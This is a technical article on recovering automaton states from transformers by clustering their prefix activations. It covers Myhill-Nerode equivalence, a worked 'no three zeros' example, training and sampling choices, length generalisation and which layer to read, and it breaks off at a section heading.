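# Clustering a transformer's prefix activations to recover automaton states

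## Automaton states, prefixes and transformer activations

Automaton extraction means constructing a small finite automaton that behaves like a trained neural network. The network learns a formal language, which is a set of strings over a fixed list of symbols. In the simplest task, it accepts the strings in the set and rejects all others. If the language is regular, a finite automaton can do this perfectly, which gives a short, exact description of the network's ideal behaviour. Researchers can then ask whether anything inside the network corresponds to that description.

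Clustering is one way to look for automaton states in a network. The experimenter runs the network on many strings and records its activations, a list of numbers, after each prefix (the part of a string read so far, including the empty string before the first symbol). The experimenter then groups lists that lie close together and treats each group as a candidate state of an automaton. The method was developed for recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a vector forward from step to step. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, carry no such vector. Much of the procedure still applies to them, but some of its justification does not. The direct evidence comes mostly from networks of one or two layers trained on very small languages.

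### Automata and equivalent prefixes

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. To run it on a string, begin in the start state and apply δ once per symbol. The automaton accepts the string if the last state is an accepting one. The extended transition function $\hat\delta$ covers a whole run at once:

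$$\hat\delta(q, \epsilon) = q, \qquad \hat\delta(q, \sigma s) = \hat\delta(\delta(q, \sigma), s)$$

Here ε is the empty string, σ is a single symbol and s is the rest of the string. The function δ processes one symbol, while $\hat\delta$ processes a whole string. This distinction matters much more for a transformer than for an automaton.

A Moore machine is a DFA in which each state has an output label from any finite set instead of accept or reject. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses this more general machine because the usual training tasks differ only in how they label the states. A network may learn to output whether a prefix belongs to the language, which symbols could legally follow it, or the state itself.

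Suppose the same continuation z is appended to two prefixes x and y. If one of the resulting strings is in the language and the other is not, z is a distinguishing extension. If no such z exists, x and y are equivalent. This equivalence sorts all possible prefixes into classes. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes, and its smallest DFA then has one state for each class.

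*Notes on State Minimization* (Trevisan and Williams, 2017) gives a short proof that a correct DFA needs at least one state for each class of equivalent prefixes. Suppose a DFA reaches the same state after prefixes x and y, but a suffix z distinguishes them, meaning that exactly one of xz and yz is in the language. Reading z from the shared state leads to a single state, so the DFA accepts both strings or rejects both, and is wrong about one of them. Prefixes from different classes must therefore reach different states.

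One state per class is also enough. Malkin (2024), in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications*, builds a machine whose states are the classes [x], where [x] is the class of x. The start state is [ε], the accepting states are the classes whose members belong to the language, and the symbol a leads from [x] to [xa]. This transition rule would be ambiguous only if two equivalent prefixes x and y had inequivalent successors xa and ya. But then some z would separate xa from ya, so az would separate x from y, which contradicts their equivalence. Reading a string from [ε] therefore ends in the class of that string, so the machine accepts exactly the strings in the language. The same argument works for a Moore machine, with labels in place of membership.

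A correct DFA may spread one class over several states, which Malkin notes can be combined without changing the DFA's behaviour, but it can never put two classes into one state. Merging can therefore fix surplus clusters but not clusters that mix classes. The number of classes can also be large even when the language has a very short description. Malkin shows that a DFA for the strings whose n-th symbol from the end is 1 needs 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for n = 10.

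### A running example: no three zeros in a row

The language of all binary strings that do not contain "000" is a convenient example. It is the fourth of the seven Tomita languages, small regular languages that have long been a standard benchmark for automaton extraction. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this binary version, while *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses the letters a and b and forbids "aaa".

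An automaton for this language only has to track how many zeros the prefix ends with and whether "000" has already occurred, so four states are enough. The 15 prefixes of length three or less fall into these states as follows.

| State | Condition | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Answer | Prefixes up to length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | no zero at the end | q1 | q0 | accept | ε, 1, 01, 11, 001, 011, 101, 111 (8) |
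| q1 | one zero at the end | q2 | q0 | accept | 0, 10, 010, 110 (4) |
| q2 | two zeros at the end | q3 | q0 | accept | 00, 100 (2) |
| q3 | "000" has occurred | q3 | q3 | reject | 000 (1) |

The state q3 is a garbage state, a rejecting state that no continuation can leave. Three extensions are enough to show that none of the four states is redundant. The empty extension separates q3 from the others, since q3 is the only rejecting state. Appending 0 separates q2 from q0 and q1. Appending 00 separates q0 from q1, because the prefix 1, which reaches q0, becomes 100 and is accepted, while the prefix 10, which reaches q1, becomes 1000 and is rejected.

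Accept and reject labels do little to distinguish these states, because 14 of the 15 prefixes have the same label. If the network has to predict the legal next symbols, q2 gets its own label because a further 0 is illegal there, but q0 and q1 still share one. Only labels that name the state distinguish all four. Finding four clean clusters in a network is therefore more informative if its training labels did not already distinguish the four states.

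### Where the method came from

A recurrent network looks like an automaton with vectors for states. It starts from a fixed vector and applies one function over and over:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden vector after t symbols and $x_{t+1}$ is the next symbol. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, puts DFAs and recurrent networks under a single definition, in which a transition function takes a state and a symbol to a new state. A DFA has finitely many states to choose from, and a recurrent network has a continuous space of them. If training pushes the hidden vectors into a few tight regions, those regions can serve as the states.

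Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network to predict the next symbol in strings from a finite-state grammar. Their cluster analysis showed that the hidden vectors encoded information about the whole path through the grammar. They reported in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989) that such a network can become a perfect recogniser for its grammar. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a clustering algorithm to extract the grammar's rules during or after training, with no prior knowledge of the grammar except that it can be regular. Omlin and Giles (1996) divided every dimension of the hidden space into q equal intervals, started from the cell containing the initial vector, and explored outwards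 symbol by symbol. They used the first vector to reach each cell to determine where that cell's transitions lead. Weiss (2021) illustrates this method step by step in *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*. Wang and colleagues point out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (with 16 dimensions, cutting each one in half already gives 65,536 cells), and other researchers turned to clustering algorithms that cope better with many dimensions.

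### What a transformer computes

A transformer replaces each symbol of the string with a vector, then passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network works on one position at a time.

Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, give a compact formal account of attention. To update position i, the layer computes a score for every available position j from the two vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $w_j$ that add up to one. The layer then forms the weighted average

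$$v = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

and combines it with $x_i$. Nothing in this formula depends on the order of the symbols. Without some further device the network could not tell 0100, which the example language allows, from 1000, which it forbids, because both contain three zeros and a one. Transformers recover the order through position embeddings, which add information about each position to its vector, or through a mask, which hides some positions from others. Many use both.

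The causal mask is important for extraction because it lets position i receive information only from itself and earlier positions. (Lin and Barcelo use a strict mask that leaves position i out of the average, but $x_i$ still enters when the layer combines it with v.) The vector at the final position of a prefix can therefore draw on the whole prefix but nothing after it. For example, the vector for 01 is the same whether the string continues with 0 or 1. A single run over a long string thus yields a vector for each of its prefixes.

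An activation vector is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one position. Adriaensen and Maene use one-layer transformers whose residual stream has 16 numbers, and they take the vector just before the last step, which converts it into output scores. Each of the 15 prefixes in the example would become a point in a 16-dimensional space. Adding a symbol to the string changes the softmax weights, so even equivalent prefixes will usually map to slightly different points. At best, the eight points for q0 will lie close to each other and away from the remaining seven, and likewise for the other states.

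### Executed and inferred transitions

Suppose the prefix 10 takes the automaton to q1, and the symbol 0 then moves it to q2. A recurrent network makes this move in one step, combining the hidden vector for 10 with the symbol 0 to produce the hidden vector for 100. A transformer has no such step, because it computes the vector for 100 by attending over the positions of 1, 0 and 0 and never uses the top-layer vector for 10. In a one-layer network, attention at the third position reads only the input vectors of the symbols, while in a deeper network it can also read intermediate results from the second position. The experimenter infers the transition by comparing the cluster of a prefix with the cluster of that prefix plus one symbol, in this case 10 and 100.

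Adriaensen and Maene describe the difference using the two transition functions above. A recurrent network's recurrent connections implement δ, while a transformer's forward pass simulates $\hat\delta$, mapping the whole prefix to a state in one step.

The lower-bound half of the Myhill-Nerode argument applies to recurrent networks almost word for word. A recurrent network that is right about all continuations must give inequivalent prefixes different hidden vectors. If it had exactly the same hidden vector after 1 and after 10, it would have to give the same answer for 100 and 1000, which would be wrong for one of them. This requirement does not apply to a transformer's top layer. Its final vectors for 1 and 10 could be identical, both representing only "accept", and it could still reject 1000 correctly because it can attend to the earlier symbols. A transformer can therefore behave perfectly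 even when inequivalent prefixes share a cluster.

Recurrent networks have their own problem, because the guarantee covers only identical vectors and a cluster groups similar ones. According to Wang and colleagues, Kolen argued in 1994 that nearby hidden vectors can drift apart exponentially fast. If they do, one cluster would seem to have several next states for the same symbol.

Researchers disagree about whether transformers have states. Zhang, Wei and Sun, who attempted extraction at about the same time as Adriaensen and Maene, regarded transformers as inherently stateless. They trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted the automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton is aligned with the recurrent network's internal states, not the transformer's. They add that the recurrent network is unnecessary, because a transformer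 that recognises a regular language must simulate a state in some form. Their objection about alignment seems right. The disagreement over "stateless" is partly about what the word means, since a transformer can assign a definite vector to every prefix without passing a state forward.

*Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that fits this second sense. A state encoder is any function that gives each prefix a state depending on that prefix alone. Both DFAs and masked transformers qualify, and the definition does not require the next state to be computed from the current one. Yang and colleagues study idealised transformers that have no position embeddings and whose attention copies from the single highest-scoring earlier position instead of averaging. They prove that these transformers define the same state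 encoders as the counter-free DFAs, up to a renaming of states. A DFA is counter-free if there is some number k such that, from any state, reading any string k times leads to the same state as reading it k + 1 times.

The running example is counter-free with k = 3. The parity language, which contains the strings with an odd number of ones, is not counter-free, because every further 1 flips the state. So the theory doesn't rule out the running example, but it doesn't guarantee a clean result either, because the matching automaton may not be the smallest one, trained transformers use softmax, and the theorem is about which networks exist, not which ones training finds.

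The evidence for an inferred transition is limited by the number of available prefix pairs. The 15 prefixes of the example contain 14 pairs in which one prefix extends the other by a single symbol. Eight of these pairs start in q0, four in q1, two in q2 and none in q3, the garbage state. The experimenter therefore needs strings of length four to observe that the garbage state leads back to itself.

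## Preparing the model and the set of prefixes

Before collecting any vectors, the experimenter has to decide which labels to train the network on, which strings to show it and how to tell whether it learnt the language. Each decision affects which clusters can appear.

### Three training tasks

*Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024), the workshop version of their Moore machine paper, compares state prediction, membership prediction and next-symbol prediction. In next-symbol prediction, the network predicts every symbol that could come next in some accepted string. The end of the string counts as a symbol and is valid when the prefix itself belongs to the language. The labels for the running example are as follows.

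| State | State prediction | Membership prediction | Next-symbol prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0 | accept | 0, 1, end |
| q1 | q1 | accept | 0, 1, end |
| q2 | q2 | accept | 1, end |
| q3 | q3 | reject | none |

A network computes its output scores from the final vector alone, so its outputs can be correct only if prefixes with different labels have different final vectors. Training does not directly reward separating prefixes that share a label, so the labels guarantee only two clusters under membership prediction and three under next-symbol prediction.

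State prediction guarantees all four states, so it is useful for testing the clustering software but poorly suited to finding out whether transformers form states without being trained to. Membership prediction is better suited to that question because its labels separate only q3 from the other states, so they don't reward the model for distinguishing q0, q1 and q2.

Next-symbol labels distinguish more states in some languages than in others. For example, the automaton for (01)\*, the strings made of zero or more copies of 01, has a start state, a state for an unfinished pair and a garbage state. Membership labels are "reject" for both of the last two, but the valid next symbols differ in all three states. The start state allows 0 or the end of the string, the unfinished-pair state allows only 1, and the garbage state allows nothing.

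### Training on accepted strings only

Next-symbol prediction resembles language modelling, and in a 2020 study of transformers on formal languages, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained only on strings in the language. In the later version of their paper, Adriaensen and Maene test how this affects the states. They trained one-layer transformers of width 16 on 10,000 accepted strings of length 32, with three random seeds per language, and tested them on strings of length 100, including rejected ones. Accuracy in the table below covers the last ten positions of each string. A perfect network has an average correct length of 101, because a start symbol precedes the string's 100 symbols.

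| Language | Garbage state? | Accuracy | Average correct length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that start with 1 | yes | 0.417 | 42.7 |
| Strings of ones only | yes | 0.000 | 10.2 |
| (01)\* | yes | 0.000 | 17.0 |
| (0(01)\*1)\* | yes | 0.000 | 10.6 |
| Parity | no | 0.471 | 15.5 |

Parity is hard for these networks whatever the training set, and the result for parity did not change. Two other languages without a garbage state, meaning a state that leads only to rejection, scored 1.000 and 0.992. The four languages with a garbage state did badly because no training prefix reached that state. The network learns from every prefix of every training string, but no prefix of an accepted string can be in a garbage state.

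The figures for strings that start with 1 fit this explanation. A network without the garbage state accepts everything after the first symbol, so it is right at all 101 positions when a string starts with 1 and at only one position when it starts with 0. If 41.7% of the test strings start with 1, the average correct length should be 0.417 × 101 + 0.583 × 1, or about 42.7, which matches the reported value.

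For this language and the strings of ones, the extracted machines agreed with the networks at every test position but had poor correctness. They were the target automata without the garbage state. The paper describes (01)\* the same way, but its table counts the full target automaton as recovered in two of three runs. If the extracted machines match these networks, which have an accuracy of zero, they can't be the full target automaton, so the count is probably a mistake.

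In the running example, training only on accepted strings with membership labels would work particularly badly. Every prefix of a string without "000" also lacks "000", so every label would be "accept" and a network that ignored its input would make no errors. Next-symbol labels would at least force the network to recognise q2.

A network can reach perfect sequence accuracy, a common evaluation measure, without representing the missing state, q3. Sequence accuracy counts a string as accepted if the network marks each symbol as valid when it arrives and the end as valid at the last position. A network that has learnt q2 marks the third 0 in 0001 as invalid and so rejects the string, whatever it predicts after 000. In the workshop version, sequence accuracy stayed high on random strings even where the predictions at individual positions were worse or barely better than those of a baseline that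 marks every symbol as valid.

The remedy is to include rejected strings in both training and testing, and to score every position.

### Sampling the prefixes

Every string should begin with a special start symbol. Without one, the empty prefix has no position at which to read a vector, and the start state can appear only through later prefixes that return to it, which some automata don't have.

Uniformly random strings are a poor sample for the running example because most of them soon enter the garbage state, q3. Only 7.8% of binary strings of length 32 avoid "000", and at length 100 the share is about one in 3,800. A test set of 1,000 random strings of length 100 would probably contain no accepted string, so a network that always answered "reject" would be correct at every final position. Sampling only accepted strings would leave out q3 entirely. A random walk that avoids q3 and otherwise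 picks symbols with equal probability spends about 57% of its time in q0, 29% in q1 and 14% in q2.

In the later version of their paper, Adriaensen and Maene weight the sampling to balance visits to the states. For this language, it is simpler to let the walk avoid q3 up to a random position and then insert "000". The experimenter should also balance prefix lengths within each state. If nearly all q3 prefixes are long and nearly all q0 prefixes are short, a cluster boundary between them may reflect position instead of state.

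The sample also has to cover transitions. The running example has eight combinations of state and symbol, and each needs many pairs of a prefix and its one-symbol extension. Long strings provide many pairs per run. For example, a string of length 32 yields 33 prefixes and 32 pairs. String lengths should also vary. If the language contains exactly the strings of even length, all complete strings in a fixed-length test set have the same label, which is why Adriaensen and Maene often test on a range of lengths such as 100 to 104.

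Strings held out at random still share most of their short prefixes with the training strings. Among 10,000 random binary training strings, nearly all of the 1,024 possible prefixes of length 10 will occur, as will about 70% of those of length 13 but only about 1% of those of length 20. Only the longer prefixes of a held-out string are likely to be new to the network, so the experimenter should remove duplicates and include strings longer than those used in training. The clustering also needs its own held-out set of prefixes that were not used to form the clusters.

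A subtler problem is that the last symbol can reveal part of the state. In the running example, every nonempty prefix in q0 ends in 1, and every prefix in q1 or q2 ends in 0. The residual stream at the final position starts out as a representation of that symbol, so two clusters sorted by last symbol would look like partial recovery of the automaton even if the network tracked nothing. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) puts a separator after the start symbol and after every other symbol, and requires the network to output the state only at the separators. The network then has to use attention to get even the latest symbol. The paper also removes the position embeddings. With this format, the vector for a prefix comes from the separator that follows it, and the first separator represents the empty prefix. This precaution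 makes languages that depend on the last few symbols harder to learn.

### Why accuracy at the training length misleads

Results on parity show that an accuracy score means little without the string length. Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2020 that trained transformers failed on parity even at the lengths they were trained on. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak proved that a softmax transformer can recognise it. Liu and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy in 2023, using state prediction, but their networks broke down on longer strings. Lin and Barcelo attribute the difficulty to sensitivity: changing any single symbol of a string changes its parity, and gradient descent seems to have great trouble finding such functions.

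Extraction could mislead on the networks of Liu and colleagues. At training lengths, these networks give the right state for almost every prefix, so their vectors could form two neat clusters with the right transitions, even though the underlying computation works only up to a certain length. An automaton extracted from those clusters would apply to strings of every length, so it would describe the network incorrectly on longer strings.

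Yang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that models with perfect accuracy at their training lengths often fail on longer strings. They trained GPT-2 models (standard causally masked transformers) on state prediction for 125 regular languages, using 10,000 strings of length up to 50 for each language, and tested them on strings of length up to 500. They kept only runs with 100% accuracy on held-out strings of the training lengths. For many languages, these runs failed soon after length 50. The pattern persisted with ten times as much training data on the 100 languages where they tried it, and with training up to length 200 on a further 50 languages.

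Networks trained on languages definable in C-RASP stayed near-perfect far beyond the training length, while the accuracy of the others collapsed. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier positions satisfy a condition and compare the counts. It is hard to tell by eye which languages it can define. For example, it can define the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, but not the language of strings built from ab and aabb. Bhattamishra and colleagues had conjectured that transformers generalise only on the simplest level of the dot-depth hierarchy, a standard ranking of regular languages. That conjecture now looks too pessimistic, because C-RASP contains languages from every level.

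For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random initialisations to find five runs that were perfect at the training lengths. A success therefore shows that some configuration works, but another model trained on the same language may still fail. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even though the selection favoured success.

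In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) prove a tighter result, that transformers with fixed numerical precision, strict masking and no position embeddings recognise exactly the languages whose smallest DFA never returns to a state it has left. They trained such transformers to classify whether strings of length up to 40 belonged to a language, then tested them on lengths 41 to 500. On five languages in the class, the transformers reached 100% accuracy in at least one run, though the average over runs was as low as 88.8% for one language. Outside the class, their best accuracy was 52.1% on parity and 87.7% on balanced brackets of bounded depth, which C-RASP can define. LSTMs reached 100% on every language in at least one run, so the training data were sufficient.

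The two studies disagree about languages such as bounded brackets. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages from the disputed region and gave the network one accept or reject label per string. The difference in labels could plausibly explain the disagreement, since a state label at every position carries far more information, but nobody has tested this by changing only the labels on the same languages.

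The running example falls outside both classes. Its automaton goes from q0 to q1 and back again, which Li and Cotterell's condition rules out. Yang and colleagues prove that if a regular language is in C-RASP, then for any strings x and y and suitably large k, the string $(xy^k)^k$ must be equivalent to $(xy^k)^k x$. For x = 0 and y = 1, the first string ends in q0 and the second in q1, and the extension 00 distinguishes these two states. A transformer without position information should therefore fail on this language beyond its training length.

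The prediction changes when the model has position embeddings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies a larger class in which attention may also depend on the distance between nearby positions. The running example belongs to this class, because a network can find "000" by checking three neighbouring symbols, but Parity is still outside it. The guarantee assumes an idealised training procedure and sufficiently long training strings, so it supports choosing position embeddings for this language, but the trained network still needs to be tested.

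In that test, accuracy should be reported separately for each length range and each target state, at every position, and on strings that visit the garbage state, because an average can hide a failure that matters for clustering. In the best run of one transformer language model that Li and Cotterell trained, the model chose a permitted next symbol 98.3% of the time. The automaton's states were still intermixed in its activations, and even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them perfectly. For two languages with 100% accuracy, a linear classifier was enough to separate the states.

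## Choosing the layer and position

Li and Cotterell separated the states in their language models with a linear classifier whose input joined the outputs of all attention and feed-forward steps at a position into one long vector. Because this vector covered every layer, their result shows that the network contained the states but not where. Clustering raises the same question, because a transformer with L layers has at least L + 1 vectors for each prefix, counting the input embedding, and the experimenter must choose which to group.

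For a one-layer network, the best-supported choice is the vector just before the output scores. For deeper networks, there is no safe way to choose the layer in advance. The state tends to appear late when the network has to output it, and may be spread over several layers when it doesn't. These conclusions are tentative because most of the evidence comes from linear probes, simple models trained to predict the true states from the activations. A probe can find a direction that encodes the state even if the activations hardly vary along it. Clustering doesn't use the true states and mostly follows the directions of greatest variation, so it can fail at a layer where a probe succeeds.

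### The vector just before the output

Adriaensen and Maene use the residual stream after the final layer normalisation, a step that gives every vector the same length. With 16 numbers per vector, that length is √16 = 4. (The learnt rescaling that usually follows can be folded into the output weights.) For two such vectors a and b at an angle θ,

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 \cdot 16 \, (1 - \cos\theta)$$

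so grouping them by distance is the same as grouping them by direction. This suits clustering, because differences in length before the normalisation have no effect on the output.

The output scores depend only on the final-layer vector at the prefix's last position, so a tight cluster of these vectors will usually have a single output label. This may not hold at earlier layers. Two prefixes can have the same vector at layer 1 and still get different answers, because layer 2 also attends to other positions.

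To check whether these vectors represent states, Adriaensen and Maene took the shortest prefix for each state and appended strings that lead the automaton from that state back to itself. The resulting vectors for each state should point in the same direction. For each language, they examined the best of three networks trained on state prediction. The vectors lined up for strings of only ones, for strings that start with 1, and for two small "gridworld" languages, in which each symbol moves a marker left or right along a short line. For the languages of strings whose length is divisible by two or by three, the vectors lined up only at the training lengths. For (01)\* and (0(01)\*1)\*, only the garbage state was well represented, and for parity the vectors never lined up.

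These networks were trained to output the state, so the result shows that compact clusters can form at this point, but not that they would form under membership labels. With two labels, the answer depends only on the difference between two scores, which varies along a single direction in the 16-dimensional space. The differences between q0, q1 and q2 in the running example could remain in the other dimensions. But no other position uses the final-layer vector, so training does not directly reward preserving them.

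### Distinctions that matter only later

Later positions can attend to the vectors of earlier layers, so training may reward a network for storing something at layer 1 that is useful only after another symbol arrives. The drawback of an early layer is that it may not have computed the whole state yet.

Both problems can occur together in a hand-built two-layer network for the running example. In layer 1, each position attends to the two symbols before it and counts the zeros at the end of the prefix, up to three. In layer 2, each position checks whether that count has reached three at any position so far. Suppose layer 2 also erases the count and leaves only the answer.

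| Prefix | Target state | Count after layer 1 | Answer after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q0 | 0 | accept |
| 10 | q1 | 1 | accept |
| 100 | q2 | 2 | accept |
| 1000 | q3 | 3 | reject |
| 10001 | q3 | 0 | reject |

Layer 1 gives 1 and 10001 the same vector, although they belong to q0 and q3. Layer 2 separates those two prefixes but merges q0, q1 and q2. Concatenating the two layers' vectors separates all four states, which neither layer does alone. It also splits q3 into four clusters, one for each count, but a later merging step can combine them. The example depends on layer 2 erasing the count. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the count survives unless layer 2 writes something that cancels it.

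Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found a similar pattern in trained networks. They generated strings from hidden Markov models, machines that move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can't always be sure of the hidden state. The best such an observer can do is to maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the next symbol x changes it to

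$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving from hidden state i to hidden state j. The bold 1 is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. In a DFA with a known start state, the observer is always certain, so the belief state is simply the current state.

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next symbol in contexts of up to ten symbols. They fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct belief states. For the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols, the final layer's activations were enough to recover the belief states. The fit held up when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and it collapsed when they shuffled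 which belief state went with which input. Reading the activations before or after the last normalisation made little difference, with mean squared errors of 0.0004 and 0.0003.

Their other process, random-random-XOR, repeats blocks of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if those two differ and 0 if they agree. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. Similarly, many of the process's 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. No single layer, including the final one, represented the belief states well, but a regression on all the layers joined together recovered them. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network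 had preserved distinctions that its next output did not depend on.

I would not read this as proof that joined layers are the right input for clustering. A joined vector from four layers has at least 256 numbers instead of 64, which gives a regression much more freedom to fit only 2,046 binary strings of length one to ten. Shai and colleagues describe the shuffling and held-out tests for Mess3 but not for random-random-XOR. A regression can also give irrelevant dimensions little weight, whereas in clustering every dimension contributes to the distance between two points, and a layer with large activations can dominate that distance. I would therefore scale each layer to the same average size before clustering joined vectors.

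A recurrent network's hidden vector must keep whatever matters for later symbols, but a transformer's top-layer vector need not. Shai and colleagues conjecture that all the layers at a position, taken together, do meet this requirement, but they acknowledge that this is much less obvious than for a recurrent network. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves random-random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Their finding therefore applies to the networks that training produced, and other networks may differ.

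The result is still relevant to the running example, where q0 and q1 allow the same next symbols. If a network trained on next-symbol labels distinguishes these states at all, the last layer may be the wrong place to look for the difference.

### Shallow networks that compute without states

A network could imitate an automaton by making one transition per layer, which would take 100 layers for a string of length 100. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that far fewer layers are enough. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the string length T.

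Their general construction composes maps instead of following states. Each symbol sends every state to a next state, so it can be written as a list of destinations for q0, q1, q2 and q3. In the running example, 0 is the list (q1, q2, q3, q3) and 1 is the list (q0, q0, q0, q3). For the prefix 0100, the network first combines neighbouring symbols. The pair 01 gives (q0, q0, q3, q3), and the pair 00 gives (q2, q3, q3, q3). Combining these two lists gives (q2, q2, q3, q3) for the whole prefix. The automaton starts in q0, so the state after 0100 is the first entry, q2.

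Each layer doubles the number of symbols a map covers, so seven layers are enough for length 100. After the first of these layers, the final position of 0100 contains only the map for its last two symbols. The prefix 1000 also ends in 00, so it would have the same vector there, although it belongs to q3. The state is available at the final position only once the map covers the whole prefix.

Even then, the vector may contain more than the state. Binary strings produce 12 different maps on the four states of this automaton. If the network stored the whole map for each prefix, a clustering algorithm could find 12 clusters, with four each for q0 and q1, three for q2 and one for q3. The extra clusters would only split states, so merging the clusters that share a state could still recover the target automaton.

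Liu and colleagues also proved that some automata need even fewer layers. In the table below, |Q| is the number of states, and O(...) means at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets.

| Automata | Depth for strings of length T | Note |
|---|---|---|
| All | O(log T) | width grows only with the number of states |
| Solvable | O(\|Q\|² log \|Q\|) | the same depth for every T, but the network may be very wide |
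| Gridworld on a line | 2 | the feed-forward width grows with T |
| Non-solvable | no constant depth | assumes limited precision and width, and an unproved but widely believed conjecture about circuits |

An automaton is solvable if it can be built from modular counters and resettable memory units. Unsolvable automata contain something as complicated as the group of all permutations of five objects. The running example is solvable because it is counter-free.

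In a constant-depth solution, the intermediate quantity may not resemble a state. For parity, one attention step can add up the ones, and the feed-forward network then computes whether the total is odd. Between these steps, the vector represents a count, which has up to 101 possible values at length 100. Clustering the vectors at this point would find something like a line of points, while clustering them after the feed-forward network could find two clean groups. Recording activations separately after attention and after the feed-forward network can therefore be useful.

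These theorems concern what a network can do. Liu and colleagues also trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of length 100. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of that length. The more complex automata needed deeper networks. Some attention heads in the gridworld networks detected the ends of the line, as the two-layer construction requires. However, Liu and colleagues do not claim that trained networks follow their constructions in general.

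### What trained networks contain at each layer

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides the most detailed layer-by-layer evidence. Each input symbol in its task is a permutation of a set of objects, and the network must output the resulting order after every symbol. The task has six states with three objects and 120 with five. Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million strings of length 100, used 90% for training, and mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 12 layers.

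Li and colleagues worked out what a probe should find under several possible algorithms. If the network simulated one step per layer, a probe at layer l should recover the state for a fraction l/T of the prefixes, where T is the sequence length. If it combined neighbouring groups, as in the doubling construction, the fraction should be 2ˡ/T. At layer 6 and length 100, these fractions are 6% and 64%. The measured accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected under the doubling construction, and they found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

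They confirmed the pattern with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. The deeper the layer, the more of the string's early positions they could patch without changing the answer, presumably because the network had already moved the relevant information to later positions.

The right layer to cluster therefore depends on prefix length. If the maximum prefix length doubled exactly with each layer, layer 3 would contain the states of prefixes up to length 8, and layer 6 up to length 64. An early layer would look excellent on a sample of short prefixes, but a sample of mixed lengths would combine prefixes whose states that layer contains with longer ones whose states it doesn't.

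Some of the networks first computed whether the overall permutation was even or odd, then worked out the rest by combining groups. On the three-object task, a probe at about layer 2 gave the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if it had narrowed the six states to the three with the right parity. Patching located the same computation at around layers 3 to 5. In the networks that combined groups without computing parity first, parity was linearly readable either at the last layer or not at all.

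Consistent transitions between clusters are not enough to show that a layer is the right one. For example, two parity clusters at layer 2 would have perfectly consistent transitions, because an odd permutation always flips the parity and an even one always preserves it. The experimenter would then extract a two-state machine from a network that tracks six states in later layers.

The method also varied between training runs, even when the only difference was the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pretrained Pythia models tended to combine groups directly, while those trained from scratch tended to compute parity first. A layer that works for one network may therefore fail for another trained on the same task.

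I am less sure how far the exponential curve carries over to other automata. Every permutation can be undone, so the first symbol always affects the final state. But in the running example, a 1 resets the count of zeros, so recent symbols often determine the state unless "000" has already occurred. Li and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanisms operate on other tasks.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found states concentrated near the output of a GPT-2-like network. Zhang, Du and colleagues tried to match individual feed-forward neurons to the 60 states of their task, and succeeded for 38.7% of the neurons in the third-last layer, 79.6% in the second-last and 90.0% in the last. But their network writes out each state before computing the next, so it has the previous state in its input and needs to compute only one transition at a time. An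 ordinary transformer has to work out the state from the symbols alone, and there is no reason to expect the same late rise in every such network.

### The position at which to read the vector

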